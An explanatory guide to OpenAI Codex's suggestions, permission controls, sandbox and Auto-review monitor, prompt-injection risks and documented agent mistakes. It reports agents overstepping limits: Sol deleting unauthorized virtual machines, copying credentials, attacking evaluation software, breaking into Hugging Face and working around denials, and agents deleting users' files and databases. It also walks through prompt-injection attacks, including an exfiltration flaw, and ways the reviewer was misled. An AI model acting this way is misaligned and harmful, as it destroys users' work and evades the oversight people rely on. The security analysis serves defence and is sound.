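The comments alone don't show which is most urgent. Codex needs the code to identify the first claim as false and Notion to determine how soon that matters. Slack contains a decision that may not be in any document yet.

At this point Codex has only read things and made a list. The developer decides which task to start, and can reject the second if the team has since changed its mind again. Codex's ordinary permissions then apply to the work. It is sensible to let the developer decide at this point, because a wrong suggestion takes only a few seconds to dismiss. But the developer sees only the list, so this check doesn't catch a comment that Codex missed. OpenAI hasn't explained how Codex ranks the tasks or whether it learns from the ones that users ignore.

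Users can build something similar to the built-in suggestions with a thread automation, which gives them more control over the sources and timing. *Codex as a Proactive Teammate* (2026) describes a thread that checks chosen sources at 9 a.m. every weekday and reports anything useful.

### How developers respond to unrequested help

Several research teams have tested proactive assistants, though none of the studies below involved Codex. In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025) had 18 people program with three versions of an assistant. The first mostly waited for prompts. The second stepped in at certain moments, such as after the user ran the program. The third did the same but also showed its own cursor and kept conversations next to the relevant code.

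The proactive versions stepped in 398 times. Participants used 53.3% of these interventions, ignored or missed 34.7%, and found 12.1% disruptive. They took about 19 seconds to interpret the proactive assistants' output, compared with 34.5 seconds for the version that waited, but they didn't finish the tasks significantly faster. On a seven-point scale, they rated disruption at 1.6 for the version that waited, 4.6 for the basic proactive version and 3.8 for the proactive version with a visible cursor. The difference between the two proactive versions wasn't statistically significant.

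Timing seems to explain a lot of the annoyance. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, studied 15 professional developers during five days of their normal work. Their assistant suggested improvements to code quality at three moments:

| When the assistant stepped in | Interventions | Developers engaged |
|---|---|---|
| After a commit | 155 | 52% |
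| After an unclear request | 35 | 46% |
| After the developer declined an AI edit | 39 | 31% |

Developers actively dismissed 62% of the suggestions that followed a declined edit, and one compared them to advertising. Someone who has just declined an edit usually wants to get on with the work, whereas a commit is a natural break. Good timing wasn't enough, because only 27% of participants called the suggestions reliable. One participant found that when a chat got long, the assistant began to repeat its plan instead of carrying it out, a problem that could also affect a thread automation.

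In *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026) propose that an agent choose the action with the highest expected benefit after subtracting the harm done by interrupting, with staying silent as one of the options. For example, a suggestion with a 50% chance of saving 20 minutes has an expected benefit of 10 minutes. Research they cite found that developers take 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption while fixing a bug, so the agent should wait for a break before making the suggestion. By this reasoning, the start of the day is a good time for Codex's list of suggested tasks, because the developer hasn't started working yet.

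Current models often speak up too soon. In *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 20 annotators judged 8,000 responses from 10 models in everyday situations, such as preparing for a trip. Of the responses they rejected, 61.2% came too early or went too far. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna gave an acceptable response 51.75% of the time and held back in 2.5% of cases. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave an acceptable response 72.88% of the time and held back in about 30% of cases.

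Finding the right task is also difficult. *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 120 tasks hidden among the emails, chats, files and business records of a simulated company. Agents had to find and complete the tasks without confusing them with finished work or a colleague's responsibilities. The 17 models scored between 0.23 and 0.70 out of 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 missed half of the tasks, while the strongest models found most of them but made mistakes in carrying them out. Letting the user choose from a list of suggested tasks avoids some of these mistakes, but it doesn't stop the agent from missing tasks.

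Memory may improve both the timing and the content of suggestions. *ProAgentBench* (2026), which uses more than 28,000 events from over 500 hours of real computer work, found that long-term memory was important to agents' performance. That supports OpenAI's decision to use memory for suggestions, although Codex's memories come from a different system.

*HALO* and *AutoBuddy* both included OpenAI models, but the *AutoBuddy* agents ran in GitHub's Copilot software. Bui and Evangelopoulos also leave Codex out of their comparison of coding agents. Under their definitions, Codex's automations are scheduled agents, which run at set times or after set events. To reach the highest level they define, Codex's suggestions would have to account for what the developer is doing at that moment and change in response to feedback. A useful first test would record how many suggestions users accept and dismiss,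 and how many important tasks the list omits.

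## Permissions, approvals and the sandbox

Several controls limit what Codex can do on the computer, whether the user requests a task or accepts a suggested one. The operating system enforces some and Codex enforces the others. They cover different actions, so a limit on Codex's commands may not restrict its clicks.

| Control | What it decides | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Screen Recording and Accessibility permissions | Whether Codex can see and operate Mac apps at all | macOS |
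| App approvals | Which desktop apps Codex can use | Codex |
| Website approvals | Which sites Codex can use in a browser | Codex |
| Prompts before sensitive actions | Whether a particular action goes ahead | Codex |
| Sandbox | Which files and network addresses Codex's commands can reach | The operating system |
| Approval policy | When Codex has to ask before a command leaves the sandbox | Codex |

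### Access to apps

Computer use needs two macOS permissions. Screen Recording lets Codex see an app's window, and Accessibility lets it click, type and navigate. Both permissions cover every app, including password managers, so Codex also asks the user to approve each app. According to OpenAI, Codex can see and act only in the apps that the user allows. macOS doesn't enforce this limit, so the user has to trust Codex to keep to it.

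Codex may also ask before a sensitive or disruptive action in an app that the user has already approved. This is probably the least dependable of the controls, because OpenAI's manual page doesn't define these actions or guarantee that Codex will always ask.

In OpenAI's settings, "app" can mean a desktop program or a plugin's connection to a service. If a user approves the Slack desktop app, Codex can click in its windows. The plugin's connection to Slack has its own settings for when ChatGPT can read from the account or act in it, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. Someone who wants to keep Codex out of Slack has to check both, as well as Codex's access to the Slack website.

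### The sandbox and its approval policy

By default, Codex can read files, edit the project folder and run commands there, but its commands have no network access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Codex can still search the web, normally through an index of pages that OpenAI maintains. OpenAI recommends this setup for projects under version control, such as Git, presumably because bad edits are easier to undo there. For other folders, it recommends a read-only sandbox.

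On a Mac, the sandbox uses Seatbelt, a framework built into macOS. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that any program a command starts has the same limits as the command, so a test script can't reach files that the command couldn't. If macOS can't enforce the chosen limits, Codex refuses to run the command.

Some folders inside the project have extra protection. Codex's commands can read `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents`, but can't change them. `.git` contains the project's history, while the other two can contain settings, skills and plugin catalogs. Without this rule, a command might loosen the limits on later ones. Codex may also need approval to commit a change, because a commit writes to `.git`.

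The approval policy determines what happens when Codex needs to do something the sandbox blocks. Suppose it needs to run `pnpm install` for the Fieldnotes website, which downloads packages. Under the default policy, `on-request`, Codex asks the user. Under `untrusted`, it also asks before running any command that isn't on a short list of safe ones. Under `never`, it doesn't ask, and the download fails. A fourth option, granular, keeps some kinds of prompts and rejects other requests automatically.

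Users can also write rules that let certain commands run outside the sandbox without a prompt. OpenAI recommends narrow rules, such as one for `pnpm run lint`, which checks code style. A rule for every command that begins with `python` would let Codex run almost anything.

The sandbox restricts a command while it runs, but doesn't restrict other programs that later use the files the command changed. If Codex adds a line to a build script and the developer runs that script in an ordinary terminal, the new line runs outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Permissions* therefore advises users to treat changes to scripts and startup files as sensitive.

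### One setting, changed with a command and with a click

The sandbox doesn't cover computer use. Suppose the developer wants Fieldnotes to open in dark mode during testing. The project contains a file of test settings, `dev-settings.json`. The app also has a Dark option in its Settings window, which saves the choice in the Mac's preferences folder, outside the project. Codex could make the change in three ways:

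| What Codex does | What it needs | In the review pane? |
|---|---|---|
| Edits `dev-settings.json` | Nothing more, because the file is in the project | Yes, as a one-line change |
| Changes the Mac's preferences with a command | Approval to leave the sandbox | No |
| Clicks Dark in the Settings window | Approval to use Fieldnotes | No |

The command and the click change the same preference. The sandbox blocks the command because Codex is trying to write outside the project. It doesn't block the click, because Fieldnotes writes the file and runs outside the sandbox. If the user has approved Fieldnotes before, Codex may not need to ask.

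The review pane shows changes to files that the project tracks, so only the edit to `dev-settings.json` appears there. The developer can read that change and undo it with Git. To find the other two, the developer would have to open the app, read the thread's record, or know where to look on the disk. Dark mode is harmless, but Codex could switch off automatic backups in the same way.

Clicks also bypass the network limit. Codex's commands can't reach the internet by default, but Apple's Mail app can, so Codex can send a message by clicking Send. MCP servers and connected apps also have their own controls. A developer can put an MCP server in the sandbox, and *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) includes an example, but this doesn't restrict the ordinary Mac apps that computer use operates.

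### Apps and prompts that are off-limits

OpenAI sets some limits that users can't lift by granting approval. Computer use can't operate terminal apps or Codex, because controlling either could let the agent bypass Codex's security policies. Terminal, the Mac's command-line app, runs outside the sandbox, so if Codex could type into its window, it could run any command there, including ones the sandbox blocks. Codex might also approve its own requests or switch to a mode with fewer limits if it could click in its own app.

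Codex also can't authenticate as an administrator or approve the Mac's security and privacy prompts. OpenAI gives no separate reason on its manual page, but the reason is probably similar. An agent that could click Allow on those prompts could give itself access the user never granted.

It is less clear whether the ban on terminal apps extends to other apps that can run commands. VS Code has a terminal panel, and Apple's Shortcuts, which Codex operated for MacStories, can run shell scripts. The manual page covers neither case. Until OpenAI clarifies this, users should be more careful about approving such apps.

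### What "Always allow" gives up

When Codex asks to use an app, the user can choose "Always allow", and Codex won't ask about that app again, even in future tasks. The permission covers the whole app. A user who chooses "Always allow" for Mail so that Codex can find one invoice also gives later tasks access to the rest of the inbox, and perhaps the ability to send email.

Choosing "Always allow" saves only a click each time, but it removes a chance for the user to notice a mistake. With background or scheduled work, the approval prompt may be the only sign that Codex is about to open an app the task doesn't need. OpenAI recommends "Always allow" only for apps that the user trusts Codex to use automatically. It is a reasonable choice for a calculator or the developer's own test app, but not for a banking app.

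Browser access is harder to judge because a browser can be signed in to dozens of accounts. Websites may treat Codex's clicks and form submissions as the user's, so OpenAI advises users to review them as carefully as their own. Browser use therefore has approvals for individual websites.

In the current ChatGPT desktop app, users can review their saved approvals in the "Always-allowed apps" list under Settings > Computer use. The "Manage" button next to Chrome opens the list of allowed websites, while the built-in browser has its own settings page. The Computer use settings also include a switch that lets ChatGPT use any app. When TechFinitive tested it, ChatGPT could operate even the Mac App Store.

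### The current permission modes

The April app offered default permissions, full access, or a custom configuration. The desktop app now has these three modes, according to OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions"), the Chinese version of its current guide:

| Mode | Inside the project | When Codex needs to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for approval | Codex can edit files and run routine commands | The user decides |
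| Approve for me | The same | Auto-review decides on eligible requests |
| Full access | No sandbox | Codex doesn't ask |

"Ask for approval" is always available, and OpenAI recommends starting with it. Users have to enable the other two modes under Settings > General before they appear in the menu. Enabling a mode doesn't select it or change existing chats. "Approve for me" appears on the settings page under its older name, Auto-review. Organizations can disable modes.

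Full access removes the protection that matters most when the model makes a mistake. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI's Codex lead linked most of a handful of file deletions in July to this mode. Desktop apps have separate settings, and TechFinitive considered full access combined with permission to use any app the riskiest choice.

### How Auto-review decides

Auto-review hands many of the user's approval decisions to a second agent. OpenAI released it in late April, about a week after the main update. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) argues that constant prompts had created risks of their own. Some people switched to full access, and others approved commands without understanding them. A sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had written rules that allowed every command beginning with `python`.

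OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the requests that go to the second agent:

- Commands that need to leave the sandbox.
- Network connections that the sandbox blocks.
- Edits to files outside the folders that Codex may change.
- Calls to plugin tools that need approval, for example because they delete data.
- Access to a new website through Browser use.

Approvals for desktop apps still go to the user. Auto-review doesn't check routine work inside the sandbox, and there is no sign that it checks each click in an approved app. It therefore does little to reduce the difference in how closely commands and clicks are checked.

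The reviewer gets a shortened record of the thread and the exact action Codex proposes. The record includes the user's messages and the results of tool calls, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can look up missing information, though it rarely does. At launch it ran on GPT-5.4 with low reasoning.

The reviewer then rates the action's risk as low, medium, high or critical. It can approve low-risk and medium-risk actions if its policy allows them. A high-risk action also needs enough authorization from the user and must not match a rule that forbids it. The reviewer denies critical actions.

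The reviewer's decision on a command can depend on whether the developer authorized it. Suppose Codex tries to delete an old Fieldnotes database from a test server. The reviewer may approve the deletion if the developer asked for it, but should deny it if Codex decided to do it just to make a failing test pass. The policy is also meant to stop Codex from sending private data to untrusted places, searching for passwords, or permanently weakening the computer's security.

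When the reviewer denies an action, Codex receives the reason and an instruction not to reach the same result by a workaround. It must find a safer method or ask the user. The turn ends after three denials in a row or ten among its last 50 reviews. In the command-line tool, the user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse.

The action doesn't run if the review fails, for example because Codex can't interpret the reviewer's answer, or if the reviewer takes too long. After a timeout, Codex notifies the main agent that the delay doesn't prove the action is unsafe. Technical faults are therefore more likely to interrupt work than to let a dangerous action through.

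### How accurate Auto-review is

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate Auto-review's effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and asked the user after the other three. Without Auto-review, all 720 requests would have interrupted the user.

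Those figures measure Auto-review's convenience rather than its safety, since a reviewer that approved everything would cause even fewer interruptions. To test safety, the researchers mainly used artificial cases, because dangerous requests are rare in ordinary work at OpenAI. The reviewer denied about nine in ten requests where the agent had gone too far on its own, and did better on the most serious attacks hidden in outside text. But attackers can adapt to a reviewer, and OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

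Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review isn't a security guarantee. They don't regard it as protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could describe a harmful request as routine or do the harm inside the sandbox. For most users, Auto-review is probably safer than full access, since it keeps the sandbox. It is harder to compare with manual approval, which depends on how carefully the person reads each prompt.

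Auto-review can use more of a plan's allowance because each check needs another model call. OpenAI says checks of browser actions are free for people signed in with a ChatGPT account.

### Company controls

Administrators can set limits that employees can't relax. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* describes how administrators can turn off the in-app browser, Browser use and computer use individually, for everyone or for selected groups.

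They can also allow only certain apps. For example, the company behind Fieldnotes could block desktop apps by default and make exceptions for Fieldnotes and Apple's Xcode. A rule identifies a Mac app by its bundle identifier, a name built into the app. For ordinary Windows programs, it uses the verified publisher and product, so renaming a program's file won't get around the rule.

Website rules work similarly, with separate permissions for opening a site, uploading files, downloading them and using debugging tools. If one rule allows an action and another blocks it, the block takes precedence. The company could let Codex read a supplier's website without letting it upload anything there.

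Codex may still ask an employee to approve an app or website that the company's policy allows. Administrators choose whether an ordinary website approval lasts for one turn or one thread, and whether employees can save "Always allow" choices. They can also stop employees from enabling locked use on a Mac, but this doesn't turn it off where someone has already enabled it.

According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, when a user starts Codex, it looks for a valid saved copy of the company's cloud rules and tries to download them if it finds none. If the download fails, Codex runs without them. A company that can't accept this can also install the rules on each computer through device management, which shouldn't depend on the download.

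In May, OpenAI (2026) described its own setup, which is stricter than the defaults in some ways and looser in others. Its employees can't turn off the sandbox, and Codex needs approval to contact unfamiliar websites. The company blocks pastebin.com, where anyone can post text, but lets Codex run certain common commands outside the sandbox without asking. Auto-review handles requests to exceed these limits. A separate AI agent uses Codex's logs to help the security team investigate alerts.

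### What happens to screenshots

OpenAI tells users to assume that, during a computer-use task, Codex may process screenshots and anything visible in the app, including files they open there.

The user's ChatGPT data controls apply to these screenshots and to other content that Codex processes. Users on personal plans may want to check whether their settings let OpenAI use this content for training. OpenAI doesn't train on Codex data from Business, Enterprise and Edu workspaces by default, according to *Configuring Codex Securely Across Every Platform and Use Case* (2026), a guide by the security company PromptArmor. OpenAI may still keep some data to monitor for abuse.

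OpenAI's manual page gives no separate deadline for deleting computer-use screenshots, whereas Chronicle's temporary files have a six-hour limit. The simplest precaution is to keep private material out of the window. OpenAI also recommends closing sensitive apps that the task doesn't need.

### Criticism of the defaults

PromptArmor argues that Codex's defaults are "tuned for utility, not security". The company sells monitoring of AI products and so has a commercial interest in such warnings, but OpenAI's documentation supports its main example. In default mode, Codex needs approval to edit a file outside the project but not to read one, so a command it runs could read a tax return in another folder without the user's approval.

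Codex's commands have no network access by default, so reading a file doesn't immediately make it public. But the file's contents can enter the prompt, which goes to OpenAI, and Codex might later pass them on through a plugin or browser. PromptArmor reported a data leak through connected apps in April and says OpenAI has since fixed it (*Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data*).

Windows users have also complained about how much Codex can read. According to Gadget Hacks, a technology site, OpenAI replied that broad read access was unlikely to change soon and suggested switching to the "unelevated" version of the Windows sandbox. That is an awkward solution because this version has weaker network isolation, according to OpenAI's documentation.

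OpenAI does offer a more precise control, although it is still in beta. With a permission profile, users can stop Codex's commands from reading particular files. These lines block files ending in `.env`, where developers often keep passwords:

```toml
[permissions.project-edit.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"**/*.env" = "deny"
```

The rule belongs in a larger profile that the user has to select. It also covers only commands, so Codex might still see the same passwords by opening the file in an approved text editor.

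PromptArmor also objects to the `on-request` policy because the model decides when to ask, and hidden instructions could influence that decision. This seems overstated, because the sandbox would still block the command even if an attacker might persuade the model not to ask. The risk is greater inside the sandbox, where Codex can change the project's files without asking. PromptArmor suggests that developers use `untrusted`, write rules for common safe commands, and turn computer use off.

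When users first open a folder in the command-line tool, they choose whether to trust its contents and see a warning about prompt injection, meaning text that tricks an agent into following someone else's instructions. If they choose to trust the folder, Codex also loads the project's settings, which can start a program outside the sandbox. Another complaint, made in PromptArmor's *OpenAI Codex PSA on Malicious Config Files*, is that the warning doesn't make this clear.

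PromptArmor reported the problem in February 2026 and received the reply "This is working intended", on the grounds that the user had already accepted the risk. The prompt does ask for trust, but someone who expects Codex to request approval before running commands could easily misunderstand what they are agreeing to. Companies can reduce the risk by allowing only approved MCP servers. Individuals can read `.codex/config.toml` before opening a stranger's project and again after downloading updates, because PromptArmor found that Codex doesn't repeat the trust prompt when the file changes.

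## Prompt injection and harmful mistakes

Codex can cause harm without exceeding its permissions. In a prompt injection, text in a page, file or message leads it to do something the user never asked for. Codex can also make a harmful mistake with no attacker involved. The damage may look the same, but the two risks call for different precautions, and OpenAI mostly tests for them separately.

### Why the April update widened the exposure

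A model receives the user's request, OpenAI's instructions and the contents of a web page in one prompt. OpenAI trains its models not to follow instructions found in the page, but this learned behavior sometimes fails. In a September 2025 safety document for GPT-5-Codex, OpenAI warned that network access and web search expose Codex to untrusted text from websites, documentation and search results. It listed leaked code, hidden weaknesses added to a program, and deleted files among the possible results.

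To steal data through prompt injection, an attacker needs an agent that reads the attacker's text, has access to the data and can send it out. A coding agent in an offline sandbox often can't send anything out, even if a malicious README persuades it to look for passwords. After the April update, a single Codex thread could do all three. Help Net Security's *Codex can now operate between apps. Where are the boundaries?* describes an agent that can use any app on a Mac, gather information through plugins and resume a task days later. Such an agent can read a stranger's email, find a customer list in another window and send it to the stranger from the user's account.

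Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 suggest how much this wider access matters. According to figures reproduced by SuperAlign, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts when the model was a coding agent with only terminal tools. When it operated a graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Extra safeguards lowered the second figure to 57.1%. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one in 200 would almost always succeed, so the model must have resisted some attacks consistently. Codex uses different models, but it also moved from terminal tools to graphical interfaces.

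### A price check that ends with a form

Suppose the developer of Fieldnotes, the invented note-taking app, asks Codex to compare what three companies charge to send newsletters. One company's page contains a note saying that AI assistants must request a quote before comparing prices. This isn't true, because the prices are further down the page.

| What happens | What could stop it |
|---|---|
| Codex opens the company's website | A website approval, if the developer hasn't already allowed the site |
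| Codex reads the note for AI assistants | The model's training to treat the note as part of the page, not as an instruction |
| Codex opens the quote form and enters the developer's name, email address and phone number | Using a browser without saved personal details |
| Codex is about to click Submit | A request for confirmation, which the developer declines |
| Codex submits the form | Nothing. The developer can only ask the company to delete the details |

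The sandbox doesn't cover clicks or typing, and Auto-review would probably check only the first visit to the site. Website approval is also weak protection here, because the developer wants Codex to visit the site and can't know in advance what the page contains.

The model can't simply ignore every instruction on a page. Many honest companies require a form before they give a price, and a shop may need a postcode before it can show delivery times. The model has to judge whether the user would want this particular step. Here, a wrong judgment leads to a few sales calls, but it could be much more serious if the form made a payment or uploaded a private document.

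### How often attacks succeed

OpenAI published its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) six weeks before the Codex update. In the tests it describes, GPT-5.4 resisted 99.8% of attacks through connectors, which link the model to services such as email, and 97.8% of attacks in the results of function calls. OpenAI cautioned that both tests used the same data as the model's training, so they didn't show how it would handle new attacks.

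That caution was justified. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 resisted only 69.7% of attacks in a test of stronger attacks through search and function calls. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, converted from OpenAI's resistance scores, so lower is better.

| Model | Search and function calls | Indirect attacks by GPT-Red | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts |
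|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 57.7% | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 43.2% | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 (Codex at launch) | 30.3% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.0% | 3.77% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 0.21% | 8.5% |

GPT-Red is a model that OpenAI trained to invent attacks. "Indirect" means the attack comes through third-party content, as in the price check, not from the user. Gray Swan is an outside company that tests AI systems. Its benchmark contains 1,810 attacks on agents that write code, call tools or use a computer. The attacks' goals include stealing data and making unauthorized payments. The scores for GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). By then, OpenAI had retired the search and function-call test because recent models did too well on it.

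GPT-Red's success rate fell by a factor of about 18 between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, while Gray Swan's fell by a factor of about three. One likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI uses GPT-Red's attacks to train its models. The two tests also count successes differently, since Gray Swan's figures allow 15 attempts. The Gray Swan figure is probably more useful for a user whose agent reads email, because a stranger can send 15 messages almost as easily as one.

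TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) points out that these percentages measure attempted attacks in test environments, and that most pages contain no attack. The percentages are therefore not the chance that an ordinary task will go wrong. The article also describes a test in which GPT-Red got an agent running a vending machine in an OpenAI office to sell an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents and cancel another customer's order. The attack worked through the agent's normal permissions, because its job required it to set prices and manage orders.

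Some defenses don't depend on the model recognizing an attack. OpenAI says Codex's default web search, which uses OpenAI's own index, reduces exposure to malicious text on live pages. Full access switches to live results by default, so a user who chooses it to avoid approval prompts also loses this protection. OpenAI introduced a Lockdown Mode against prompt injection in April, but PromptArmor reported in May that it didn't cover Codex.

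### Two documented vulnerabilities

In April 2026, PromptArmor reported to OpenAI that hidden instructions could make Codex send out the full text of sensitive emails, including legal and medical ones. The attack worked in the default permission mode and needed no action from the user. PromptArmor doesn't mention any real victims in its account.

The security company BeyondTrust found an earlier flaw in how Codex handled GitHub branch names. Codex put these names into commands without checking them properly, so an attacker with access to a shared repository could hide a command in a branch name and steal the GitHub access tokens of others working on the project. BeyondTrust reported the flaw in December 2025, and OpenAI had fixed it by late January, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI Codex flaw let attackers steal GitHub access tokens through command injection*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported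 in March that OpenAI had tightened its input checks and limited what the tokens could do and how long they lasted.

The branch-name flaw was an ordinary programming error that OpenAI could correct in the code. An attacker could exploit it without using deceptive text to manipulate a model. Prompt injection is harder to fix permanently because a patch that blocks one misleading message may not block another.

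### How injected text can persist through memory

An injected instruction normally has no effect after the thread ends, but with memory on, it can last longer. Suppose Codex submits the quote form and the developer doesn't notice. The model that later summarizes the thread might record that the user requests a quote before comparing prices. This note would look like the developer's own preference, and Codex could act on it weeks later on a different website. Deleting the original thread wouldn't necessarily remove the note.

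The best defense is the setting that excludes threads with outside content from memory generation. PromptArmor recommends it to companies that use memory, and suggests that the most cautious ones turn memory off. The tests above measure whether an attack works during one task, so they don't show how often a false memory would form or how long it would last.

Chronicle, which made memories from screenshots, added another route for prompt injection. OpenAI warned in the feature's manual page that Chronicle increased this risk, and that if the user browsed a site with malicious instructions, "Codex may follow those instructions." This could happen if the site was on the user's screen, even if Codex hadn't visited it.

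Its replacement, Computer History, probably reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, because the accessibility data it collects can include text from a window. Excluding browsers and email from the recording would help more.

### Mistakes without an attacker

Codex can also open the wrong window, misread a request or delete the wrong file without any prompt injection. OpenAI hasn't said how often Codex uses the wrong window. The closest evidence comes from tests in the GPT-6 Astra system card, in which models used workplace apps for email, messaging, sales and project management. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks confusing, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items, but each task had a safe solution.

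OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when the model must stop and ask the user. The policy is on by default.

| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
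| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy more than halved Sol's overall rate but made little difference to Astra's, which was already low. It didn't reduce Astra's data leaks. A model asks for confirmation only if it recognizes a step as risky, and sharing a document with the wrong colleague may look like routine work.

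Misread instructions can cause damage when the task involves deleting something. The GPT-5.6 system card describes a case in which an OpenAI employee authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines by name. Sol couldn't find machines with those names, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine may have been lost.

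GPT-5.4, the model in Codex at launch, also had trouble protecting users' work. It scored 0.86 on OpenAI's test of avoiding destructive actions, slightly below GPT-5.3-Codex. In longer and harder tests, where it had to undo its own changes while someone else was editing the files, it preserved the user's work 53% of the time, compared with 8% for GPT-5.3-Codex. Committing changes to Git before asking for a cleanup is therefore sensible. According to Tabbit, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding destructive actions, so it doesn't seem to have been clearly safer in this respect.

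Agents can also be too persistent, understanding the goal but going too far to reach it. In another case from inside OpenAI, a job couldn't read its cloud files, so Sol searched hidden folders for saved login credentials and copied them to another machine. The user had asked it to keep the job running, but hadn't authorized it to find or copy credentials. OpenAI found that Sol did such things more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely, and suspected that its greater persistence at high reasoning settings was part of the cause. It advised people to supervise the model, particularly on long tasks, which is difficult with automations and background work.

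GPT-6 Astra is better than Sol at stopping when it is blocked. In one OpenAI test, after running into a barrier such as an error denying access, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. After Auto-review denied an action, Sol tried to get around the decision in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating a similar command, and Astra never did. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 of its employees' Codex tasks, and Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehavior than Sol.

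In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while working on difficult security exercises in an evaluation. It was OpenAI's most serious agent incident of the year. The Codex app wasn't involved, but the agents were of the same general kind, and their behavior resembles over-persistence. OpenAI later built a test in which models could cheat on such exercises by attacking the surrounding evaluation software. At its maximum reasoning setting, Sol made a substantial attack in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI ran this test without its usual cyber safeguards and chose the hardest problems, so Sol's rate doesn't show how it behaves in ordinary coding work.

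### The file deletions of July 2026

The best-documented mistakes by Codex itself followed the release of GPT-5.6. According to *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026), three developers separately reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted files or live data. One of them, the investor Matt Shumer, lost most of his Mac's home folder during a cleanup task. According to the AI Incident Database's *OpenAI Codex*, he was using a high-autonomy mode called Ultra, and a second agent that was supposed to review the work ran the deletion command. Shumer stopped the command partway through.

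Software engineer Bruno Lemos lost a production database, the live data behind a running service. Vaughan (2026) writes in *The Agentic Blast Radius* that Sol had decided on its own to run "destructive integration tests".

On July 16, Willison quoted OpenAI's Codex lead, Thibault Sottiaux, as saying that the deletions happened most often in full access mode, without the sandbox or Auto-review. According to Sottiaux, the model would try to change `$HOME`, the variable containing the location of the user's home folder, to point to a temporary folder, and then mistakenly delete the real home folder. This fits Shumer's case well, but it doesn't obviously explain how Lemos lost a database.

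Vaughan argues that every reported deletion took place in full access mode with no sandbox, though Sottiaux said only that this was the most common situation. The default sandbox should block the command that deleted Shumer's files, but it wouldn't stop Codex from deleting files by clicking in Finder, the Mac's file manager, if the user had approved that app.

OpenAI said it would change the instructions it gives the model, guide users toward safer permission modes and add protections to the harness, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*. By August 20, it had updated Codex to check the target of a deletion command before running it, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026). This check should catch a command aimed at the home folder by mistake, but it is less likely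 to help when Codex deletes a project file the user still needs.

Users have reported similar problems with models other than GPT-5.6. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user of GPT-5.4 describes asking Codex to remove unnecessary files from a project and losing about 700 GB from the computer's main drive. In a more recent complaint about GPT-6 Sol, *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, the user lasertiger puts the cost at more than $10,000. These are the users' own accounts, without an explanation from OpenAI like the one it gave in July, but they are a reason not to assume that the August fix solved the problem.

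### Is user approval enough?

TechRepublic argues that human approval should remain mandatory for payments, credentials, data exports, changes to access and destructive operations. The confirmation tests support this, since asking the user cut Sol's unauthorized transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. Approval also lets developers apply knowledge that the model may not have, such as whether they want a quote from the newsletter company.

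But user approval works only if Codex requests it. GPT-5.4 requested approval when it should have in every test involving a financial transaction or high-stakes communication, and in 94% of the other cases. PromptArmor's email attack required no approval, so a user would have had no chance to refuse.

The user also has to read the request, and most requests are harmless. In Trębacz and colleagues' sample of 720 requests, Auto-review denied only 7. If those decisions were right, a person reviewing the same requests would have seen about 100 acceptable ones for every one worth refusing. People can easily stop reading when so few requests need refusing. OpenAI's researchers gave this approval fatigue as one reason some people switched to full access.

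*Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* describes a user who turned on full access because the sandbox made it awkward for Codex to create files, then lost about 240 GB of data. This is only one anecdote, and there doesn't seem to be a published experiment on how often Codex users approve harmful requests. Still, the anecdote and OpenAI's own observations suggest that frequent interruptions can push people toward less safe settings.

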